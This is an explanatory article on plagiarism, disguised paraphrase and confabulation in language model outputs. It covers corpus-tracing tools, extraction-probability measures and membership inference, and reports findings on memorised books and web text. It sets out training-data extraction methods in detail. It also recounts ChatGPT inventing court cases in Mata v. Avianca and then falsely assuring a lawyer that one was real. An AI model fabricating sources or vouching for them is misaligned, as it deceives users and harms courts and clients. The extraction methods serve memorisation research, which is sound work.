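# Plagiarism, confabulation and paraphrase in language model outputs: how they are detected and what studies from late 2024 to 2026 found

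## What are copying, disguised paraphrase and confabulation in a language model's output?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people use them to draft essays, research papers and legal briefs. A model may repeat a passage from its training text, which is copying, or restate someone's work in new words without credit, which is disguised paraphrase. It may also produce a claim, quotation or reference that has no basis, which is confabulation. The model produces all three by the same process of continuing text, which leaves no record of where a sentence came from.

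### How a model writes

A model reads and writes tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

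Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come from training. A developer runs the model over a training corpus, a very large body of text, and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights. *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (Carlini, 2020) gives an example. A model will give "lamb" a high probability after "Mary had a little". But if one training document repeated "Mary had a little wombat" many times, the model might continue with "wombat", and a reader could not tell that a single document was responsible.

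Every document in the training corpus changes the same set of weights, and nothing records which document caused which change. When the model runs, it outputs only a list of probabilities for the next token, with no separate output for a source. The mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, therefore argues that current models do not keep, and cannot in general recover, a map from passages of their output to the documents behind them. A model can output an author's name, but it generates the name like any other word, as a probable next token.

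A model can still memorise particular passages. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model would do best at its training task by memorising what follows every sequence of tokens in the corpus. Real models fall far short of that overall, but come close for some passages. If a model gives each correct next token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, its chance of producing the whole passage is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. At 0.5 per token, the chance drops to roughly one in a quadrillion. So a model tends to reproduce a given long passage either readily or almost never.

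Memorisation in this sense is often harmless. When Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 the words "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA", it continued with 94107, a correct postal code for the city and a fact that needs no attribution.

### Text from the weights and text from a search tool

Many systems now combine a model with a search tool, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. The legal scholar Danny Friedmann describes how it works in *Great Disappearance Acts* (2026). Software turns the user's question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of documents in a collection. It then gives the model the closest documents or snippets, along with the question and an instruction to prioritize the retrieved text. The model still writes its answer token by token.

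Such a system records which documents it supplied and can list them, but it has no equally dependable record of which sentence is based on which document. Mossel calls the link between generated claims and retrieved documents "imperfect". Part of the answer may also come from the model's weights, so a reply with ten links can contain a sentence that none of the linked pages supports.

Friedmann uses the word "semi-plagiarism" for answers that list sources without making clear which part each source supports, and applies it to Google's AI Overviews and to the search company Perplexity. The label fits Google better because, by Friedmann's own description, Google puts its references at the end of the text, while Perplexity attaches small numbered buttons to particular segments. The complaint against Perplexity is mainly that readers overlook the credit. Such credit may be worth little to the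 publisher. For example, in June 2024 two Forbes journalists reported on tests of a secretive drone project run by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The next day Perplexity sent its subscribers a generated version of the story and released a generated podcast on it, crediting Forbes only through small "F" buttons.

A checker can compare an answer with the documents that a search tool supplied. But to trace text that the model produced from its weights, the checker needs the training corpus, which most developers keep secret.

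### Three questions that separate the failures

Most cases can be classified by whether a source exists, whether the output keeps its words, and whether the output credits it. These include a fourth failure, misattribution, in which the output credits a real source with something the source does not contain.

| Failure | Does a source exist? | Does the output keep its words? | Does the output credit it? |
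|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Yes | Yes, exactly (verbatim) or in long blocks with small changes (near-verbatim) | Usually not |
| Disguised paraphrase | Yes | No, but it keeps the content or method | No |
| Confabulation | No | There are none to keep | There is nothing to credit, though the output may name an invented source |
| Misattribution | Yes, but it does not support the claim | No, though the output may put invented words in quotation marks | Yes, wrongly |

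*Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (Lee, Le and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of copying and disguised paraphrase. GPT-2 reproduced a columnist's short biography from the news site Breitbart word for word. A version of GPT-2 with extra training on COVID-19 papers wrote that cardiovascular disease, diabetes and hypertension raise the risk of severe illness. A paper in its training data had reported much the same associations in other words, with numbered references to the supporting studies. Lee and colleagues count this as plagiarism by paraphrase. A human reviewer might well accept it, because so many medical papers made the same statement that it could not be credited to any one of them. The label is easier to defend when the content is particular to one author, such as a proof or an experimental method.

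The examples in the last two rows come from a court order in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). The federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, checked the decisions cited in a judicial opinion that ChatGPT had invented. Some did not exist, while others were real and had correct names and citations but were irrelevant to the point at issue. For example, *In re Rimstat* was cited on how a bankruptcy suspends other lawsuits, but it is about penalties for lawyers' misconduct.

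Some references could fit more than one category. The invented opinion also cited a 2008 appeals decision called *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*. No such decision exists, but the Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 1996, on a different question. One auditor could record the citation as a fabricated reference, meaning a citation to a work that does not exist, while another could record it as a real work cited with errors. Counts of fabricated references therefore depend on the rule the auditor uses.

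One matching document proves that a source exists, but a failed search is weak evidence that none does when the corpus is secret or the source is in another language. Mossel applies this point to AI-generated research, where the same lemma counts as evidence of reasoning or of plagiarism depending on whether someone can point to a near-duplicate in the training data.

### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

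Most machine-learning researchers and journalists call invented content "hallucination". Lawyers use the word too. Friedmann writes that models "hallucinate", and the publisher Dow Jones complained of hallucinated news in its 2024 lawsuit against Perplexity. But in medicine, a hallucination is the perception of something that is not there, and a model that makes up a court case has not misperceived anything. Neurologists use "confabulation" for a false account that a patient with damaged memory gives to fill a gap, without meaning to deceive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology preferred that word in its 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI.

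The choice of term matters somewhat in practice, because researchers use "hallucination" for several different things. Some apply it to any statement that a supplied document does not support, even a true one, so two published hallucination rates may not measure the same failure. "Confabulation" also has a broad and a narrow meaning. Broadly, it means any content presented as fact that no source or fact supports. Researchers who ask a model the same question many times often reserve the word for arbitrary inventions, where the made-up answer changes from one attempt to the next.

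### Plagiarism without intent, and copyright

Whether a program can plagiarise depends on how plagiarism is defined. Lee and colleagues treat it as a relation between two texts, the reuse of content without permission or citation, and they classify GPT-2's output without considering anyone's intent. Mossel uses the term "automated plagiarism" for a misattribution built into generation itself.

Plagiarism can also be defined as something a person does, as it is in the US rules for research supported by the Public Health Service. Under those rules, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a finding of research misconduct requires proof by a preponderance of the evidence that someone departed significantly from accepted practice and did so "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly". Credible evidence of honest error must also be given due weight. A program cannot meet the condition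 about intent, but a researcher who publishes its output might, and the case against someone who never searched the literature would probably depend on whether that was reckless.

Friedmann, drawing on the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, identifies two injured parties in most plagiarism: the author, who loses the credit, and the readers, whom the plagiarist deceives about the source. The author's loss is the same whether or not anyone intended it, but it is harder to say who is responsible for the deception. Mossel describes how readers can be deceived without anyone lying: the user asks whether a result is new, the model reports that a search found nothing, and the user then announces a discovery. A definition based on a person's conduct is hard to apply here, because the author has lost credit but there may be no one to blame. "Disguised paraphrase" avoids this difficulty because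 it describes only the text, so the user's conduct can be judged separately.

Plagiarism differs from copyright infringement. Plagiarism concerns credit, and it can cover ideas, concepts and the reporting of facts. Copyright covers only the expression of ideas, and an infringement claim must show that the copier had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Printing a whole chapter of a new novel under its author's name probably infringes copyright, but it is not plagiarism. Rewording a theorem from a colleague's paper without naming the colleague is plagiarism, though probably not infringement. Copying without credit from a book whose copyright has expired is plagiarism only.

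Rewording a text does not always avoid copyright infringement, however. Friedmann notes that replacing each word with a synonym may still infringe, and that copying the details of a plot can too, because an idea worked out in sufficient detail becomes expression. In *Salinger v. Random House* (1987), a US appeals court held that a close paraphrase can infringe. A copyright owner can sue over infringement, subject to defences such as fair use. Plagiarism as such, by contrast, is neither a crime nor a civil wrong in American law, and it is mostly universities, journals and employers that punish it.

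### The record before 2024

Many researchers once expected large models to copy very little. GPT-2's average error was only about 10% lower on its training text than on unseen text, which suggested that it had learned general patterns and memorized few particular pages. Carlini and colleagues (2021) showed that this average hid exceptions. They generated a large number of samples and checked 1,800 to which GPT-2 gave an abnormally high probability. Over 600 were verbatim training text, including one person's name, address and phone number. Because the team selected suspicious samples, this result does not measure how often GPT-2 copies in ordinary use. Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, estimated that at least 0.1% of all GPT-2 outputs contain long copied strings. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports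 that Carlini and colleagues' attack verifiably recovered about 0.00001% of the training data. Lee and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-2's output with a public re-creation of its corpus and sorted the matches into verbatim, paraphrase and idea plagiarism, in which one text condenses or expands the core content of another. For ordinary GPT-2, between 0.47% and 0.70% of documents contained verbatim plagiarism, depending on how the software picked tokens, and the other two types were rarer. Under one common setting, 0.46% of documents from a version trained on COVID-19 papers copied those papers verbatim, 5.48% paraphrased them and 4.85% reused their ideas. A search for exact matches would have missed most of this plagiarism. Lee and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because their detector found only 30% to 41% of known idea cases in two tests. But in a manual check, only 62% of the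 idea cases it flagged were correct, so the idea figures could be too high or too low.

Confabulation became widely known through a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Roberto Mata had sued over a knee injury from a metal serving cart that struck him on a flight, and Avianca replied that the claim came too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz, who thought ChatGPT was a "super search engine", asked it to argue that the deadline did not apply, then to "provide case law", then for more cases. The resulting filing, in March 2023, cited six decisions that did not exist but looked authentic at a glance. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, for example, had a docket number, a page reference in the official series of appeals decisions and a panel of three real judges, one of them from the wrong court. Schwartz later asked ChatGPT whether it was a real case, and ChatGPT answered that it "does indeed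 exist". Avianca's lawyers reported on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases, but Schwartz and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, stood by them until 25 May. The judge, Castel, ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, to write to each judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. He based the sanction on the lawyers' bad faith, and wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done in March or April.

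## How is copied text detected?

Someone who suspects a model of copying can search the training corpus for the text, compare the output with a particular work, or measure how likely the model is to produce a known passage. The choice depends mostly on what the developer has released. A few developers publish the corpus and more publish the weights, but outsiders can see only the outputs of most commercial chatbots. The table also lists membership inference, which uses the probability a model assigns to a text to guess whether the text was in its training data.

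| Method | What the checker needs | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the training corpus | The full corpus, with an index, and an output | The same words are in the corpus |
| Comparing an output with a known work | Only an output and the text of the work | The output reproduces part of that work |
| Measuring the probability of a passage | The weights, or an interface that reports token probabilities, and the passage | The model produces the passage at a known rate |
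| Membership inference | Token probabilities, the passage and preferably a similar model that never saw it | The passage may have been in the training data |

### Searching the training corpus

Scanning several trillion tokens for every phrase would take far too long, so search tools build an index first. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) used a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end, and the array lists where each suffix starts, with the suffixes in alphabetical order. For example, the suffixes of "aabaca" in alphabetical order are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. Their starting positions give the suffix array, which is 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4, counting the first letter as 0.

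Sorting puts all occurrences of a search term next to each other. The four suffixes that begin with "a" come first in the list, so "a" occurs four times. To find a term, a program checks whether it comes before or after the middle entry alphabetically, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. A list of a trillion entries takes about 40 such steps. Infini-gram does this with tokens instead of letters. Its index needs 7 bytes per token, and on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens it counts a phrase of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average.

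OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, applies this index to the institute's own OLMo models, whose training data is public. For each token position in an output, the tool finds the longest run of tokens starting there that also occurs in the corpus (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). It does this with a single search for all the text from that position to the end of the output. The corpus almost never contains that whole text, but the search still ends where the text would belong in the sorted list, and one of the two neighbours there shares the longest possible beginning with it. For example, a search for "abc" in the toy string ends between "abaca", which shares its first two letters, and "aca", which shares only the first, so the longest match is "ab".

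OLMoTrace then discards matches that lie inside longer ones and keeps the rarest of the rest, with the number kept capped at 5% of the number of tokens in the output. It measures rarity by multiplying the frequencies of a match's tokens, which favours long runs of unusual words. An earlier version kept the longest matches instead, and the documents it found were less relevant. The tool fetches up to ten documents for each match, merges overlapping matches, and ranks the documents by how well their words fit the conversation. In a test with outputs averaging 458 tokens, searching 4.6 trillion tokens for matches to one output took about 4.5 seconds. When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of Hobbit fan fiction. Liu and colleagues warn against treating such a match as the cause of the output. The model may have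 learned the phrase elsewhere, or put it together from common words.

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, adapted the procedure to check thousands of outputs in one batch. Their program, SimpleTrace, works in four steps:

1. At each token position, find the longest run that occurs in the corpus, and discard runs that lie inside others.
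2. Keep the rarest runs, again up to 5% of the number of tokens.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each run.
4. Merge overlapping runs, but only if the merged text also occurs in the corpus.

OLMoTrace lacks the condition in step 4, so it can highlight a passage that no single document contains in full. It also ends every match at the end of a sentence, while SimpleTrace can report a copied paragraph as one match. Barmina and colleagues tested SimpleTrace on 360 passages from three corpora. It returned the source document for 357 and different documents with the same text for the other three. The index takes the most resources. For the roughly 6 trillion tokens of OLMo 3 32B's training data, it fills 52 terabytes and took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to build.

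A single changed word breaks an exact match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. Beyond 15 tokens, the new names split the match into short fragments that many files share, and the tool no longer ranked the true source first.

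### Comparing an output with a known work

If the corpus is secret, a checker can still compare an output with a work that the model may have copied. A simple measure is the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For "The cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on a mat", it is four words long ("the cat on mat"). This measure overstates copying in long texts, because any two English novels share thousands of ordinary words in the same order. Counting only the longest unbroken run, which is two words in the example above, understates copying, because one altered word in the middle of a copied chapter would halve the score.

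Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, designed near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, as a compromise. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Find the longest run of words that the two texts share, then repeat the search in the text before it and the text after it. This gives a list of matching blocks in order.
2. Merge neighbouring blocks if no more than 2 unmatched words separate them in either text, then drop blocks shorter than 20 words.
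3. Merge again, allowing gaps of up to 10 words, then drop blocks shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matched words in the blocks that remain.

Both merging steps also require the gap to be about equally long in the two texts. If m is the total from step 4 and |B| is the number of words in the reference text B, then:

nv-recall = m / |B|

Suppose the reference is a story of 1,000 words, and an output shares five blocks with it, of 60, 45, 30, 70 and 12 words. One changed word separates the first block from the second, and eight changed words separate the second from the third. The last two blocks are far from the others and from each other. Step 2 joins the first two blocks into one of 105 words and drops the 12-word block. Step 3 joins the 30-word block to the 105-word block, making 135 words, and drops the 70-word block because it is too short to count alone. So m is 135 and nv-recall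 is 13.5%, although the five original blocks contain 217 matching words.

Ahmed and colleagues chose these limits to avoid false alarms, and accepted that they would miss some copying. For example, an output that repeats one 90-word paragraph exactly has an nv-recall of zero. The measure can also miss passages that the output reproduces in a different order from the book.

Published figures under this name are not always comparable. Barmina and colleagues divide by the number of words in the output instead of the reference, and scale the minimum block length to the output, down to four words for the shortest outputs. A 200-word output copied entirely from a 77,000-word novel would score 100% on their version and about 0.3% on the original. Their version is better for measuring how much of an answer is copied, and the original for measuring how much of a book a model has reproduced.

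### Measuring the probability of a passage

Someone with access to a model's weights can test directly whether it reproduces text from its training data. In the standard test, researchers take a 100-token passage from a training document and give the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix. The passage counts as extracted if the model continues with exactly the other 50, called the suffix. Most studies use greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable next token, so each prefix has only one possible continuation and the result is either yes or no.

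Chatbots usually pick tokens with some randomness, so a greedy test can miss text that they would produce. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the open model Pythia 12B. The model's greedy answer matched the first 36 tokens of a suffix. The correct next token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding picked a different one and the rest of the answer drifted from the original. With the correct token in that position, every remaining token would have been right. When each token is instead sampled from the 40 most probable, a common setting, the model produces the entire suffix 16.2% of the time. A user who tried ten times would have an 83% chance of getting the passage at least once, even though the greedy test records a failure.

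Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability itself. This takes no sampling. The software runs the model once over the full passage and multiplies the probabilities of the 50 suffix tokens. If the result is p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this probability is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. It reaches 0.95 after about 3,000 attempts. A passage that one user would probably never see may therefore turn up repeatedly if many users send the same prompt.

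A probability of 0.001 is also a common cut-off for calling a passage extractable. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) validated it in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, a study of 200 books and 14 models. The cut-off is stricter than it looks, because a 50-token suffix reaches 0.001 only if its tokens have a typical probability of about 0.87.

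### Near-verbatim matches and beam search

The probability of the exact suffix can still understate the risk, because it ignores copies with trivial changes. A model that always writes "money— that" where the book has "money—that" scores zero. Adding up the probabilities of all close variants is impossible in practice, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has over a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens. Sampling works but is slow, because a reliable estimate for a passage near the 0.001 cut-off takes about 100,000 samples.

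*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a method that needs less computation. Beam search builds several continuations side by side. At each token, the program extends each of the 20 most probable partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable of the resulting 800. After the last token, it keeps all 800. It then adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true suffix, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

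The sum is a lower bound on the probability of the model producing the text or a close variant. The probability of each counted continuation is exact, and any variant the search missed could only raise the total. The bound is useful because memorised text stays near the top of the model's token rankings, which is the part the search covers. A 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.001 can depart from the model's top-ranked token at most nine times. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

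In one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the model Llama 1 13B produced the exact suffix with probability 0.143, while the beam search found at least 0.716 for the suffix and its close variants together. The method also found more extractable passages. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data:

| What counts as extracted | Greedy decoding | Probability of at least 0.001 |
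|---|---|---|
| Exact suffix only | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Up to five edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

So the usual greedy, exact test found less than a quarter of what the most inclusive one did. Rates stayed near zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model was trained, which suggests that the extra matches under the looser rule were not just coincidences. The gap can be wider for a famous book. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 of the 4,324 extractable passages qualified only when close variants were counted, and 1,289 of those had no chance of appearing exactly. Many of the differences were in spelling or punctuation, perhaps because the training data contained several editions.

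### How long a match must be

Short matches are weak evidence of copying, because a model that has learned English will produce stock phrases without copying them. Barmina and colleagues searched the training data for sentences it did not contain and still found matching runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens on average. The longest chance match was 49 tokens. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026).

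*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how the minimum match length affects false positives. OLMo 2 32B was given prefixes from 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and from 5,000 passages dated after its training. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token suffixes, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and one of the newer ones, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

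The same comparison can set the cut-off for a probability score. A passage counts as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than nearly all comparable passages that it never saw. For Wikipedia passages, the cut-off was 0.95 with 10-token suffixes and 0.000009 with 50-token suffixes. For whole books, Cooper and colleagues used a later book by the same author as the comparison. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, including passages with probabilities as low as 10⁻²¹, which would practically never appear in the model's output. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A model can therefore memorise far more text than a user could extract, so claims about memorisation and extraction need separate evidence.

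A disputed 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, shows how short matches can mislead. It reported that models with extra training on one author's novels could reproduce up to 85–90% of some other books. Its measure counted every run of five or more words that matched anywhere in the book, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt. The prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. Cooper gives an invented example in which a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk down to the marsh. A model that had never seen the book could then write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and match eight words of it.

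The paper did not include a test of the same procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how many matches arise this way. Cooper, who points out this gap, helped develop nv-recall, a rival measure, but the gap is still serious. It affects the coverage figures more than the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words and which Cooper accepts as genuine.

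A long match can be unimportant if the text is boilerplate. Barmina and colleagues had OLMo 3 32B generate text without a prompt and inspected 100 outputs that matched its corpus. Of these, 72 were code or coding exercises. The other models they tested often reproduced software licences, web page templates and formulaic notices from old newspapers. The training data usually held many copies of such text, so a match does not identify a source, and few people expect credit for a standard licence. To assess plagiarism, a checker should also count how many training documents contain the passage, because a long match with only one document is much stronger evidence that the model copied a particular author.

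If the training data is secret, researchers also have to rely on a long match as evidence that the work was in it. Ahmed and colleagues make this inference for commercial models, and they count only matches of at least 100 words, which are very unlikely to be coincidences. The inference fails if the prompt or a search tool supplied the text. Some researchers also object that models can complete passages that were removed from their training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that near-duplicates of those passages may have remained.

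### Why membership inference is weaker evidence

Membership inference tries to determine whether a model was trained on a given document. The simplest version averages the probabilities that the model gives to the document's tokens and treats a high average as a sign that it was. But predictable text gets a high average even if the model wasn't trained on it, so better versions subtract the score given by a reference model that wasn't trained on the document. Many published tests of these methods used old documents as the training examples and recent ones as the unseen examples. The two groups differed in topic and style, and simple programs could tell them apart without access to the model.

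Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem with a controlled experiment. They paired 7,814 documents with others of similar source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one of each pair to include in the training data. They then repeated the last stage of training of OLMo 2 1B, with the chosen documents replacing some of the original data. They had a better reference model than any outside checker would have, because the Allen Institute's own version was otherwise trained on the same data in the same order.

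Even so, the signal for a single document was faint. Training on an arXiv paper once made its tokens about 2% more probable on average. Yet arXiv papers outside the training data became about 4% more probable, apparently because the model had trained on others like them. For documents used once in training, the main test ranked a training document above one not used in training 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of documents outside the training data, it caught 3.8% of the training documents. If one document in a hundred had been in the training data, about 96% of the flagged ones would be false alarms. A refined score with a separate cut-off for each type of document caught 31.4%, but methods without a reference model did little better than chance.

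*What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who can plant text in the training data can push the accuracy of membership tests well below random guessing. A direct match is easier to defend because anyone can compare the two texts. It also shows that the model produced the words, while membership inference concerns only what the model trained on.

Membership inference works better when the model was trained on a document several times, or when the test covers a whole collection. Banaei and colleagues could identify most arXiv papers once the model had been trained on them between four and eight times. For collections, 13 matched pairs of documents gave an 80% chance of detecting the training, if the checker had a close reference model and similar documents known to be absent from the training data. A newspaper might therefore learn whether a developer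 trained on its archive, but not whether the model had copied any particular article.

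## How much training text do models reproduce?

In ordinary use, chatbots reuse many short phrases from the web, but long copied passages are uncommon. In a 2024 test, about one answer in 40 contained a copied run of 100 characters or more. People who deliberately try to extract training text can get far more, including nearly all of some famous novels, but most books researchers have tried yield little or nothing.

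### Everyday requests

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 everyday writing tasks, such as a travel blog post about Rwanda or a tutorial on setting up a web server. None of the four companies discloses its training data, so the team searched 10 terabytes of web text from before April 2022. They counted a character of output as copied if it was part of a run of at least 50 characters that also appeared in this web text, and they deducted any text that came from the prompt.

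By this measure, between 7% and 15% of the average output overlapped with the web. The Gemini models had the lowest rates and Claude 3 Opus the highest. But a run of 50 characters is only about nine words, a quarter of the length researchers usually require before calling a match extraction. Some matches were distinctive, such as a phrase about microwaves from GPT-4o that appears on only a handful of web pages. Others were stock phrases like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse".

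Longer matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of outputs contained a copied run of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code in its web server tutorial. A few outputs consisted almost entirely of text copied from several sources. The models also repeated quotations from interviews and films, sometimes attributing them to the wrong speaker or to no one.

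The amount of copying depended heavily on the task. Explanatory writing overlapped with the web at least three times as much as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles had more than 27% overlap on average. When the models wrote short stories from prompts on a Reddit forum, half of the stories contained no match.

People reuse phrases too, so Aerni and colleagues ran the same search on Reddit stories and explanations and IMDb film reviews that people had written after the models were trained. The median human text had no match in any of the three groups, while the models' medians ran as high as 7.5%. The human film reviews nevertheless had a mean overlap of over 7%, because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied reviews on other sites. Human copying was therefore concentrated in a few texts, while the models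 copied small amounts in much of their output.

Some of the models' overlap is probably conventional phrasing. To estimate how much, the team asked the models to write news articles about events from before and after each model's training. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so perhaps half of the overlap for those events came from memorised reports and the rest from the way news stories are usually written. The team also found similar rates in about 73,000 real conversations between users and somewhat older chatbots.

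OpenAI argued in 2024 that "regurgitation" is rare unless someone provokes it. These results support that claim for long passages but not for short ones.

### Tests against the real training data

A web search can miss copying because a model may have trained on text the search did not cover. Barmina and colleagues avoided this problem by testing three models whose training data is public, and they traced every output with their program SimpleTrace. The models were Comma, which has 7 billion weights; DFM Decoder, which is Comma with further training on mostly Danish text; and OLMo 3 32B. All three are base models, which continue text and have not been trained to be chatbots.

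The team gave the models five kinds of input: nothing, one common word, an everyday sentence, a sentence from an unseen source that resembled the training data, and the first 50 tokens of a training document. They removed any sentence that occurred in the training data. They checked DFM Decoder against both its English and its Danish corpus, which made four combinations of model and corpus, and collected 10,000 outputs for each input in each combination. The table gives the share of outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens for four of the five inputs.

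| Input | Outputs with a match of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| A sentence resembling the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9% to 41.4% |

Prompting with the openings of training documents produced near-verbatim recall at 4 to 57 times the rate of prompting with the two kinds of sentence. The rates for sentences are low and roughly agree with the figures for chatbots, where fewer than 2.5% of outputs contained a match of this length. However, they apply to a single attempt, and when the team sampled ten outputs for each everyday sentence, 3.3% to 7.2% of the sentences led to at least one long match.

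Without a prompt, near-verbatim recall was at least as high as with the openings of training documents in three of the four combinations. The difference was statistically clear only for OLMo 3, where recall was nearly three times as high without a prompt. In the fourth combination, DFM Decoder wrote mostly in Danish, so little of its output matched the English corpus. Prompting with a single common word such as "The" also led to about as much copying as the document openings did in three of the four combinations.

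Most of the long matches without a prompt were often-repeated boilerplate such as licences, code and templates, but some were passages that occur only once in the corpus. When the team counted only those passages, 6.6% of Comma's outputs without a prompt had a long match, compared with 5.1% of those that began from a training document. Few people send a chatbot an empty prompt, though, and Barmina and colleagues warn that chatbot training could change these rates in either direction.

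The standard extraction test, which checks only whether a model continues a training document correctly, would have missed most of the long matches in this experiment because they came from other documents. The models produced the correct continuation for 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of cases.

Code needs a separate comparison because programmers often write the same function in nearly the same way. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) found that when OLMo 3 32B completed Python functions from its training data, 1.6% of the completions were near-verbatim, compared with 1.2% for a reference model. Only 0.5% of the functions were ones that OLMo reproduced and the reference model did not, so OLMo was probably predicting most of the apparently copied code rather than recalling it.

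### Books in open models

The best evidence about books comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 such models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. They drew 100 at random and chose the other 100 by hand, including bestsellers and books by authors who were suing Meta. Because half the books were chosen by hand, the results do not give an average for the whole collection.

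The team gave the model 50-token passages from each book, starting a new one about every ten characters, and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50 tokens. They measured coverage, the share of the book that falls within at least one continuation with a probability at or above a chosen threshold. The table shows coverage at a threshold of 0.01 for three models trained on Books3. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

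| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*, with coverage below 2% for both large Llama models in the table, even at the usual cut-off of 0.001. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*, and about 49% of *The Alchemist*. The same model could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, so a developer who quoted that average alone would give a misleading impression of how much of *1984* it had memorised.

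Low coverage can also understate what a model has memorised, because coverage depends on prompt length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Longer prompts did not produce a similar increase for some other books.

To check for false positives, Cooper and colleagues repeated the test on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. They found nothing above the cut-off except copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4 on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, and the model reproduced only four short stretches of this one, all famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama.

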